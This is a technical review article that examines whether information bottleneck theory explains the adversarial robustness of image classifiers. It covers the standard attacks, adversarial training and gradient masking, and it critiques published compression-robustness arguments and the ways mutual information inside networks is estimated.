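# Information bottleneck theory as an explanation of adversarial robustness in neural networks

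## Adversarial examples, mutual information and the information bottleneck

Information bottleneck theory is a branch of information theory about how to summarise data for a purpose. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed that a good summary of an input keeps whatever the input reveals about some quantity of interest, such as the name of the person in a photograph, and drops everything else. Machine learning researchers later applied the idea to neural networks, and some have used it to explain adversarial robustness, which is how well a network withstands tiny, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Roughly, they argue that an attacker can exploit irrelevant detail that a network retains, so a network that discards this detail should be harder to fool.

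### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) kept the weights fixed and searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would move it into another class. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a change that people could barely see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

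Random noise harms accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced the networks' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the networks still labelled about half of them correctly. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. Many of the adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on different images.

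Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of how small changes to an input can have a large effect on a network. Suppose one unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the sum by εmn. With 784 pixels (the size of an MNIST image), weights averaging 0.05 and a shift of 0.1, the sum moves by 3.9, although no pixel changes by more than a tenth of its range. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linear behaviour in many dimensions is the main cause of adversarial examples. Their account competes with the bottleneck explanation because it doesn't rely on information theory.

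Researchers define a "small" change using a norm, which measures the size of the change, and a limit ε on that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two pictures. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) consider a picture x that the network classifies correctly. They call a picture z an adversarial example at x if the network assigns z to a different class, the distance from x to z is at most ε, and every pixel value in z is within the allowed range. A common ℓ∞ limit for small colour photographs is 8/255, about 0.031, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

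Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a given attack and ε, and it means little unless both are stated. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist.

### How the standard attacks work

The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture indicates, for every pixel, which direction raises the loss and how steeply. Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on it. FGSM computes the gradient once, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the full ε:

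x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

At ε = 0.25 this single step made one of their MNIST networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

One big step can overshoot, since the loss surface of a network curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Proj( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here Proj moves the picture back within the permitted distance ε whenever a step takes it outside. The attack usually begins at a random point within that distance. A restart repeats the run from another random point, and the attacker keeps the most damaging result. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around individual pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. It conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do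 much better.

That conjecture assumes that gradients are useful for finding attacks, which is not true of some networks. Croce and Hein traced one failure to the usual loss, cross-entropy. Every term in its gradient has as a factor either the probability of a wrong class or the difference between 1 and the probability of the correct class. When the correct class's probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1, the computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, and it changes none of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Nearly all its gradient entries were zero, and PGD barely reduced its accuracy until they divided the scores by a constant.

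They assembled AutoAttack as a remedy. It runs four attacks and leaves the user no settings to choose:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm on a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling the scores cannot affect;
- FAB, a gradient-based attack of another design;
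- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and simply queries the network up to 5,000 times per picture.

Croce and Hein tried the attack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 networks. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence. Much of the evidence on bottlenecks and robustness looks different depending on whether the experimenters used an attack this strong.

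### Adversarial training

The most dependable defence is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem, where θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs that the attack produces. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the weights using the perturbed images in place of the originals, and then attacks the updated network with the next batch.

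Adversarial training needs a strong inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had already mixed FGSM examples into training and reduced the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large ε, a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to them and has no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD also requires a larger network, and the smallest ones that Mądry and colleagues trained this way predicted the same class for every input.

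For two networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD, accuracy fell as the attack got stronger:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 steps (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps (MNIST) or 20 steps (CIFAR-10) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

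These figures date from 2017 and later methods improved on them, but researchers have used them as a reference point for other defences. They also show that the defence lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. With ordinary training, the wider network that Mądry and colleagues used reaches 95.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Gradient masking

A defence can defeat gradient-based attacks by making the gradients useless, without removing any adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and concluded that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially.

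The gradients can go wrong in several ways. A defence may include a step with no derivative, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues handled this by running the network normally but substituting a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. A defence may also add randomness, which makes a single gradient mostly noise, so the attacker should average over many draws. Or it may chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Gradient problems can also arise unintentionally, as in the over-confident CIFAR-10 network above.

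Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one;
- an attack without access to the network's internals (a black-box attack) beats one with full access (a white-box attack);
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs;
- random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- raising ε substantially does not raise the attack's success.

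A simple related check is to run the attack with ε = 0.5. When pixels range from 0 to 1, this allows the attacker to turn every image the same flat grey, so if a ten-class network still scores well above 10%, the attack is faulty.

The absence of these signs is weaker evidence than people have assumed. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied a defence that adds learned amounts of random noise inside the network and that had shown none of the five signs. The tests used 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at ε = 2/255. Under ten-step PGD, robust accuracy was 65.4% for adversarial training alone and 70.3% for adversarial training with noise in the weights. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the 70.3% fell to 62.7%, so the noise had made the network slightly less robust.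 This result matters for bottleneck networks because the usual methods of training them also put random noise into one of the layers.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a quantity Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result.

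The mutual information between A and B is the average amount by which learning A reduces one's uncertainty about B:

I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A)

The last term is the entropy of B that remains once A is known. The measure is symmetric, so knowing either variable reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount.

Suppose a label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a feature F, also 0 or 1, agrees with it 90% of the time. Without F, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. Once F is known, one label has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. So F and Y share 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. A coin flip would agree with Y 50% of the time and share 0 bits with it, so 90% agreement provides less information than it may seem.

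If G is a noisy copy of F with the same error rate, G agrees with F 90% of the time. G matches the label Y when both steps are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. By the formula in Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, G then carries about 0.32 bits of information about Y, less than F does. This loss illustrates the data processing inequality, which states that if G depends on Y only through F, then I(G;Y) ≤ I(F;Y), so processing F cannot add information about Y.

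A network is a chain of this sort. The first layer depends on the label Y only through the input X, the next layer depends on X only through the first, and so on. Each layer's activations form a representation T, a random variable computed from X. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) explains that neither I(T;Y) nor I(X;T) can then increase from one layer to the next. Later layers can still make the information easier for the last step of the network to use, but mutual information does not measure this.

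Mutual information does not depend on the distance between inputs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby point out that any reversible relabelling of the inputs leaves it unchanged, even one that swaps the identities of the images arbitrarily. Adversarial examples are defined by distance, because the perturbed input must lie within ε of the original. An explanation of robustness in terms of mutual information therefore has to connect mutual information to distance at some point.

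### The bottleneck objective

The standard theory of lossy compression describes how far a signal can be compressed while keeping distortion below some level. To use it, someone has to choose a measure of distortion, and nobody knows the right one for speech or images. Tishby and colleagues proposed choosing a second variable instead, and preserving the information the signal carries about it. If that variable is the transcript, a speech recording can be compressed by orders of magnitude without losing any of that information, whereas preserving the speaker's identity requires keeping other parts of the recording.

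Applied to classification, the second variable is the label Y. A representation T is sufficient if it keeps all the label information in the input, I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). It is minimal if, among sufficient representations, it has the smallest I(X;T), so that it holds nothing beyond what the label requires. The information bottleneck turns the two demands into one objective, and T should make it as small as possible:

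−I(T;Y) + βI(X;T)

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalizes information about the input with weight β, so a larger β means stronger compression.

As an illustration, let X be eight independent fair bits and let the label be the first of them. With β = 0.1, four candidate representations compare as follows:

| Representation T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
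| The whole input | 8 bits | 1 bit | −0.20 |
| The label bit alone | 1 bit | 1 bit | −0.90 |
| A copy of the label bit, right 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | −0.48 |
| A constant | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The whole input is sufficient but not minimal, while the label bit is both and scores highest. T can never hold more information about the label than about the input, so with β above 1 the penalty for each bit would exceed its possible benefit, and the constant would score highest instead. Useful values of β therefore lie between 0 and 1.

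Papers differ in where they place β, which can mislead readers comparing them. Tishby and colleagues, and later Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, minimise I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), with β on the label term, so a large β means weak compression. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) uses the form given here, with β on the compression term. Taking the reciprocal converts one to the other, so a β of 100 on the label term is equivalent to a β of 0.01 on the compression term. A single paper can also mix the two forms. Zaidi and colleagues put β on the compression term in their objective, but their solution for Gaussian data keeps more dimensions of the input as β grows, which fits a β on the label term.

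Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best representation. In the convention used here, it assigns an input x to a code t with probability

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) · exp( −(1/β) · D[ p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t) ] )

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. An input tends to go to a code whose label probabilities resemble its own. Inputs that predict the label equally well in the same way end up together, and a higher β tolerates cruder groupings. The solution is implicit, since p(t) and p(y|t) depend on the very assignment that the formula defines, and one finds it by iterating.

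### Reading an information plane

An information plane is a plot with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis, where each layer of a network is one point. Layers that retain more information about the input lie further to the right, and layers that retain more about the label lie higher. The data processing inequality implies that no point can lie higher than I(X;Y) or above the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal. It also implies that neither coordinate can increase from one layer to the next.

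For a task with two equally common classes and a label that the input fully determines, the ideal point is (1 bit, 1 bit), where the layer holds only the one bit that determines the label. In a toy task from Korshunova and colleagues, for example, the sign of one feature determines a balanced label, and the optimal bottleneck keeps 1 bit about the input. A layer at (8, 1) has the same information about the label but also holds seven surplus bits about the input, like the whole input in the table above.

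Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby built a balanced two-class task from 12 binary inputs, with 4,096 equally likely patterns. The input therefore sits at 12 bits on the horizontal axis, and at about 0.99 bits on the vertical axis because the labels are very slightly random. The patterns fall into 64 groups that may differ in their label probabilities, so a representation would have to record the group to keep all the information about the label. That can take up to 6 bits, whereas about 1 bit captures nearly all of the information. The information curve, the line of best achievable trade-offs, runs between these extremes, and each value of β corresponds to a point on it.

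Both coordinates of the information plane are averages over ordinary inputs, so a layer's position does not by itself give its network's robust accuracy. Researchers mostly use the plane to track a network during training, recomputing each layer's point as the weights change and joining the points into a path. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported paths that first climb and then drift slowly to the left, as the layer loses information about the input. Other researchers dispute whether this compression phase exists.

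## The argument that compression makes networks robust

Neither axis of the information plane measures robust accuracy, so anyone who wants to explain robustness by compression needs an argument linking the two. Researchers rarely write it out in full. It has three premises:

1. Training makes a network's layers discard information about the input.
2. What they discard is what adversarial perturbations exploit.
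3. A representation that carries less information about the input moves less when the input moves slightly.

If this argument is right, robust networks should carry less information about their inputs than fragile ones do, and forcing a network to compress should make it more robust.

The second prediction does not need premise 1, because someone training a network can impose compression even if it does not happen on its own. A strong reading of premise 1, on which ordinary training already discards everything irrelevant, also conflicts with the evidence. Together with premises 2 and 3, it would imply that ordinarily trained networks are robust, but Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every network they studied. A defender of the argument therefore has to say that ordinary training compresses too little.

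Too much compression can also hurt accuracy and robustness. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) trained networks on MNIST with a compression penalty and found that the error rate rose sharply once the representation held less than log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits about the image, the minimum needed to tell ten digits apart. *Adversarial Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports the best robustness at the knee of the trade-off curve between compression and prediction, rather than at maximum compression.

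### A linear classifier

A classifier that computes a single weighted sum shows why the argument is plausible. Suppose it predicts the label from a few relevant measurements, but its sum also includes 784 irrelevant pixels, each with a weight of size 0.01. Such weights can remain after training because irrelevant pixels correlate slightly with the label by chance in any finite training set.

As in the weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues described, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can shift the score by 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784. If the relevant measurements put the score 0.5 above the decision threshold, that shift would make the classifier get the picture wrong. Shifting each measurement randomly up or down by 0.1 would typically move the score by only 0.028.

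Setting the 784 weights to zero removes the attacker's shift entirely. It also compresses the input, because the score then carries no information about those pixels. Accuracy does not drop, because those pixels never predicted the label.

However, the example assumes premise 2, because the attacker can change only irrelevant pixels. If those pixels helped predict the label, a good bottleneck would keep them and the attacker could still use them. The argument would therefore fail at premise 2 for fragile features, which predict the label but which a small perturbation can reverse.

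### Who has held the argument, and how firmly

Alemi and colleagues offered this argument as an intuition. Their method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), trains a network on a computable bound on the bottleneck objective. The network maps each image to a probability distribution over codes, and the classifier receives a random sample from that distribution. Alemi and colleagues reasoned that this makes it "more difficult to pass small, idiosyncratic perturbations through the latent bottleneck".

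Suppose the cloud has a standard deviation of 1 and a perturbation moves its centre by 0.1. The old and new clouds overlap by 96%, so the classifier's output will rarely change. If the centre moves by 3, they overlap by only 13%. The intuition works only if a small change in the image causes a small change in the code. That is premise 3, so the intuition assumes the premise and can't support it.

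Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, hypothesized that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and fail in several other ways, because they retain too much information about the training data. His ideal representation T satisfies I(X;Y) = I(X;T) = I(T;Y), so it holds exactly the information the task needs. He suggested that such a representation weights each feature by its importance for the label. An attacker who relies on a fragile feature would then have to change it much more, perhaps by more than ε allows. But Fischer called the link to adversarial robustness "less clear" than the link to ordinary test accuracy, and he set out to test it by experiment rather than prove it.

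Fischer and Alemi (2020) made premise 3 a design goal in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*. They wanted to make networks less sensitive to their inputs by limiting the complexity of the representation, and they described their work as primarily empirical. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) made a version of the first prediction in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, but they measured Fisher information instead of mutual information.

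Later papers often state the idea with less caution. *IB-RAR* (2023) adds the bottleneck to the training objective as a defence. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (2024) equates redundant information with adversarial noise and infers that deeper networks may benefit more because they have more steps for filtering it. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) states that a lower bottleneck loss indicates "higher robustness of a model". The second prediction still motivates new defences, such as the one in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026).

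Korshunova and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had found a clear explanation of how bottleneck models become more robust. *Adversarial Information Bottleneck* says that bottleneck methods based on random noise are good at removing irrelevant information, but calls their resistance to adversarial perturbations "far less impressive".

In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) keep the general idea but replace I(X;T) with a measure based on synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination. For example, if a label is 1 exactly when two fair coin flips differ, either flip alone provides 0 bits of information about the label, and the pair provides 1 bit. Their complexity term penalises information about correct predictions that is available from a single feature or from all features but one.

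They trained networks on MNIST under FGSM attacks of different strengths. The usual I(X;T) hardly differed between attack strengths, whereas the new term stayed high at ε = 1.0. But with pixels between 0 and 1, ε = 1.0 allows an attacker to set any pixel to any value, and the attack badly hindered learning. The new term may therefore reflect the failure to learn rather than the vulnerability of a network that has learned.

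### What a minimal representation guarantees

The best formal support for premise 2 comes from Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. They define a nuisance as anything that affects the input but is independent of the label, such as the position of an object in a photograph. If T keeps all the label information in the input, then for every nuisance N that reaches T only through the input,

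I(T;N) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y)

In the earlier example of eight fair bits, a copy of the whole input can hold at most 8 − 1 = 7 bits of information about nuisances, and it reaches that limit because it includes the seven surplus bits. A representation that keeps only the label bit holds none. Compressing a representation while keeping its label information therefore removes information about nuisances.

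Achille and Soatto also prove that the last layer of a network is the least sensitive to nuisances, provided it keeps all the label information. They warn that this does not justify simply adding layers, because deeper networks are harder to train to keep all of that information. They also argue that the noise in ordinary training biases networks towards minimal representations, which gives premise 1 some theoretical support.

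Some papers treat an adversarial perturbation as one more nuisance. Achille and Soatto describe VIB as improving resistance to "adversarial nuisances". *T-ADD* (2025) presents a defence for networks that estimate the direction a signal comes from. It describes an adversarial input as a clean signal plus a perturbation, and counts the perturbation among the nuisance components that the bottleneck should discard.

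But the attacker chooses the perturbation based on the label. In the linear example, the attacker lowers the score for inputs from one class and raises it for inputs from the other, so anyone who saw only the perturbation could work out the label. With two balanced classes, the perturbation carries one full bit of information about the label. A nuisance must carry none, so the inequality doesn't apply to the perturbation. The inequality also describes inputs as they ordinarily occur, and a perturbed picture may not be such an input.

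### The split-computing theorem

Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, claim to have rigorously proved a link between compression and robustness. In split computing, a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the representation T to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker can perturb T in transit.

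Zhang and colleagues' first lemma states that I(T;Y) "quantifies" the robustness of a layer. The proof uses the data processing inequality, I(X;Y) ≥ I(T;Y) ≥ I(Ŷ;Y), where Ŷ is the network's output. They take I(Ŷ;Y) as the robustness of the whole network and conclude that its upper bound, I(T;Y), measures robustness at the layer. But the inequality contains neither a perturbation nor ε. It limits how well the network can do on ordinary inputs, and a network can do very well on those without being robust.

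They supported the lemma with a small network that classifies 99.42% of MNIST digits correctly. They attacked the images with PGD and estimated I(T;Y) on the attacked images by five methods. Three of these estimate a lower bound on the true value and two an upper bound:

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.68% | 78.64% | 1.22% |
| MINE (lower bound) | 2.01 | 1.78 | 1.19 |
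| NWJ (lower bound) | 1.28 | 1.01 | 0.45 |
| CPC (lower bound) | 2.25 | 2.11 | 1.51 |
| CLUB (upper bound) | 9.88 | 9.51 | 8.61 |
| DoE (upper bound) | 27.44 | 22.03 | 5.08 |

Zhang and colleagues treat the shared downward trend as confirmation. The two upper bounds are uninformative because I(T;Y) can't exceed the entropy of a ten-class label, which is at most 3.32 bits (2.30 nats). The lower bounds do fall, but not in proportion to accuracy. The MINE estimate loses about two fifths of its value, while accuracy drops to 1.22%. That is far worse than the roughly 10% expected from guessing, so the network's errors must be systematic, and systematic errors still carry information about the label. The experiment also follows a single network under increasingly strong attacks, so it can't show whether networks with higher I(T;Y) are more robust.

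The compression-robustness theorem comes next:

I(T_adv;Y) = I*(T;Y) − O( |T||Y| / √n )

T_adv is the representation under attack, and I* is the label information that an ideal version of the network would have. |T| is the number of values the representation can take, |Y| is the number of classes, and n is the number of samples. According to the theorem, a smaller representation loses less label information under attack, but one that is too small also lowers I*.

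The last term comes from a known result that estimates of mutual information from n samples are off by at most about this amount. Zhang and colleagues then argue that because adversarial examples are designed to reduce performance, the information under attack must lie at the bottom of that range.

This step doesn't work, because estimation error arises when a random sample doesn't exactly match the full distribution. An attacker doesn't draw samples at random, and nothing confines the damage to the range of sampling error. The formula doesn't contain ε, so it implies the same loss at ε = 0.01 as at ε = 0.10. In the table above, accuracy falls from 98.68% to 1.22% between those two values, while n and |T| stay fixed. The formula also implies that the loss would vanish with enough data, however large the perturbation.

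The size of the term is another problem. A layer of 20 on/off units has about a million possible states. With ten classes and a million samples, the term comes to about 10,000, up to an unspecified constant, yet the label information can't exceed 3.32 bits. To bound worst-case damage with a term that depends on sample size, the proof would need a further assumption linking the attack to the sampling, and it has none. Fischer cited a similar bound, but only to argue that compressed networks should do better on ordinary test data.

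Their second theorem holds that attacks on T do less harm than attacks on the input, and a corollary extends this to deeper layers. The theorem compares attacks that cause the same loss of information, whereas the experiments compare attacks with the same ε. On VGG16, a standard image network, PGD at ε = 0.003 succeeded on 98.8% of pictures when it perturbed the input, 50.3% when it perturbed an early layer, and 6.5% when it perturbed a late one. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but activations have no fixed range. Doubling a layer's activations and halving the next layer's weights leaves every decision unchanged but halves the size of the same ε relative to the activations. Some of the apparent robustness of deep layers may therefore come from the scale of their activations.

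The most direct test of compression used ResNet152, a much deeper network, with a narrow layer inserted. Attacks on the representation succeeded less often with a 12-channel layer than in the original network. Cutting the layer to 3 channels brought no further gain and mostly made the network more vulnerable, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.47% to 70.01%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to a lower I*. But one term in the theorem improves with compression and another worsens, so the theorem would have been consistent with either result.

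### Averages and the worst case

Mutual information is an average, but robust accuracy depends on the worst input near each image. A layer can therefore look almost ideal on the information plane even when the network has no robustness.

Take a balanced two-class task in which the picture determines the label, and let T be the network's decision. T equals the label except on a set of pictures with total probability 0.001, split evenly between the classes, where T is the opposite label. T depends only on the picture and takes its two values equally often, so I(X;T) is 1 bit. The error rate of one in a thousand leaves about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the label, so I(T;Y) is about 0.989 bits. The layer is therefore at (1, 0.989), close to the ideal point of (1, 1), and the network classifies 99.9% of pictures correctly. Now suppose every picture is within ε of a misclassified picture with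 the same true label. An attacker can always move to that misclassified picture, so robust accuracy is zero.

Such a set is not hard to construct. Let each picture have 784 pixels with whole-number values from 0 to 255, and let the network give the wrong answer whenever the values add up to a multiple of 1,000. The network will then get roughly one picture in a thousand wrong. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 steps can move the total through a range of more than 6,000, and so can always reach a multiple of 1,000. If the network instead made its mistakes only on pictures that never occur in ordinary data, the layer would be at exactly (1, 1) and robust accuracy could still be zero.

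More data would not help, because the example already assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution. Measuring I(T;Y) under attack, as Zhang and colleagues propose, does not help either. When every attack succeeds, T is always the opposite of the label, so T still determines the label exactly. I(T;Y) therefore rises from 0.989 bits to 1 bit as accuracy falls from 99.9% to zero.

Korshunova and colleagues raise the same objection about training. A bottleneck loss does not explicitly penalize mistakes on perturbed inputs within ε of a training image, so the network's decision boundaries can pass within that distance of the image.

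### The reply from smoothness

A defender can answer that real networks don't check whether pixel values add up to a multiple of 1,000. Perhaps the networks that training produces vary more gradually. The usual way to make this precise is a Lipschitz condition, which requires a constant L such that, for any two inputs,

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖

If f is the score and the decision threshold is 0, no attack within ε can change the decision on a picture whose score is more than Lε from 0. In the linear example, the irrelevant pixels alone contribute 784 × 0.01 = 7.84 to L for the ℓ∞ norm, and multiplying by ε = 0.1 gives the shift of 0.784 again. The output of the multiple-of-1,000 rule can change when one pixel changes by a single step, so the rule would need a very large L.

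Compression can plausibly help if the network is also smooth. In Fischer and Alemi's conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), the network adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its code. In the method's simplest form, the compression penalty averages out to a multiple of the squared distance between a picture's code, before the noise, and a learned centre for its class. Stronger compression therefore pulls the codes of pictures in the same class together. For a one-dimensional Gaussian code, cutting I(X;T) from 2 bits to 1 reduces the spread of the codes from 3.9 to 1.7 times the noise. If the code also can't change abruptly between neighbouring pictures, a perturbed picture's code should stay near those of its class.

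But low mutual information doesn't imply smoothness, as the multiple-of-1,000 rule shows, so anyone defending the argument has to add smoothness as a fourth premise. Westphal and colleagues try to connect the two by arguing that a function whose output carries much information about noise in the input must vary sharply, and that functions whose outputs carry less have smaller Lipschitz constants. The second claim is unreliable for attacks, because it relies on random noise and attacks aren't random. The linear score moves by about 0.028 under random changes and by 0.784 under attack, and a measure based on random noise reflects only the smaller figure.

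Similar evidence comes from β-VAEs, networks that compress pictures and then reconstruct them, with β again setting the strength of compression. Korshunova and colleagues cite Cemgil and colleagues, who attributed these networks' vulnerability to attacks to an objective that can't control the encoder away from the training data. Raising β is not enough unless something else forces the encoder to be smooth. Korshunova and colleagues suggest combining bottlenecks with a penalty on curvature or with adversarial training. Either addition could improve robustness by itself, so measuring what compression contributes would also require training networks with the addition but no bottleneck.

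## How information inside a network is estimated

To test premise 1, that training makes a network's layers discard information about the input, researchers need to measure I(X;T) throughout training. But in most networks the true I(X;T) is either infinite or a constant that training can't change. The values researchers plot are estimates that mostly reflect how tightly a layer's activations cluster.

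### Why the true value is infinite or constant

An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose a layer has one unit whose activation is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Dividing that range into intervals of width b and recording only which interval the activation falls in gives 1/b equally likely outcomes, so the record has an entropy of log₂(1/b) bits. The input determines the interval, so all of that entropy is information about the input. Ten intervals give 3.3 bits, a thousand give about 10 bits, and every halving of b adds another bit.

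The interval depends on the input only through T, so by the data processing inequality I(X;T) is at least log₂(1/b). This holds for every b, however small, so I(X;T) is infinite. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, notes that the same result holds for continuous inputs and many common activation functions. Digital images can take only finitely many values, but so many that he considers a continuous model appropriate.

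Researchers often treat the dataset as if it contained every possible input, each with probability 1/N. If all N inputs give different activations, T takes N equally likely values, and

I(X;T) = H(T) = −N · (1/N) · log₂(1/N) = log₂ N

Because the input X determines the layer's activations T, the mutual information I(X;T) equals the entropy H(T). If the inputs are equally likely and each produces a different T, this entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of inputs, whatever the network has learned. That gives 12 bits for the 4,096 input patterns in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task and 13.3 bits for the 10,000 test images of MNIST.

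Different inputs almost always give different activations. With a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, a unit gives two inputs the same output only if their weighted sums are exactly equal. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this happens only for a negligible set of weights, even in a layer with fewer units than the one before it. The activations for two inputs may differ only in a distant decimal place.

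If T identifies the input, it also contains all the information the input carries about the label, so I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). Every hidden layer would therefore stay at about (12, 0.99) on the true information plane throughout training on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the movement in earlier plots came from estimation error rather than changes in mutual information. Premise 1, taken literally, is false for such networks.

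### Binning

Binning rounds the activations before counting them. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the output range of each tanh unit into 30 intervals. A bin is a combination of intervals, one for each unit in the layer, so a layer of three units has 27,000 bins. The researcher runs every input through the network, counts how many land in each bin, and uses each bin's share of the inputs as its probability. The entropy of these probabilities is the estimate of I(X;T). Counting the labels within each bin gives the estimate of I(T;Y).

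Suppose a layer has one unit, the bins are 0.5 wide, and five inputs give activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The first three share a bin, and so do the last two, which gives

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits

The true value is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, because all five activations differ. Now let the first three inputs belong to one class and the last two to another, and rescale the activations:

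| Activations | Inputs per bin | Estimated I(X;T) | Estimated I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 and 2 | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Ten times as large | 1 in each of five bins | 2.32 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Half as large | 5 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The true values are 2.32 and 0.97 bits in every row. The network's decisions can also stay the same, because the next layer's weights can compensate for the rescaling. Only the size of the activations relative to the bins changes.

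Goldfeld and colleagues varied the bin width used to estimate I(X;T) in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network. With wide bins, the estimate changed during training. As the bins got smaller, the curves of the estimate over training converged to a flat line at 12 bits.

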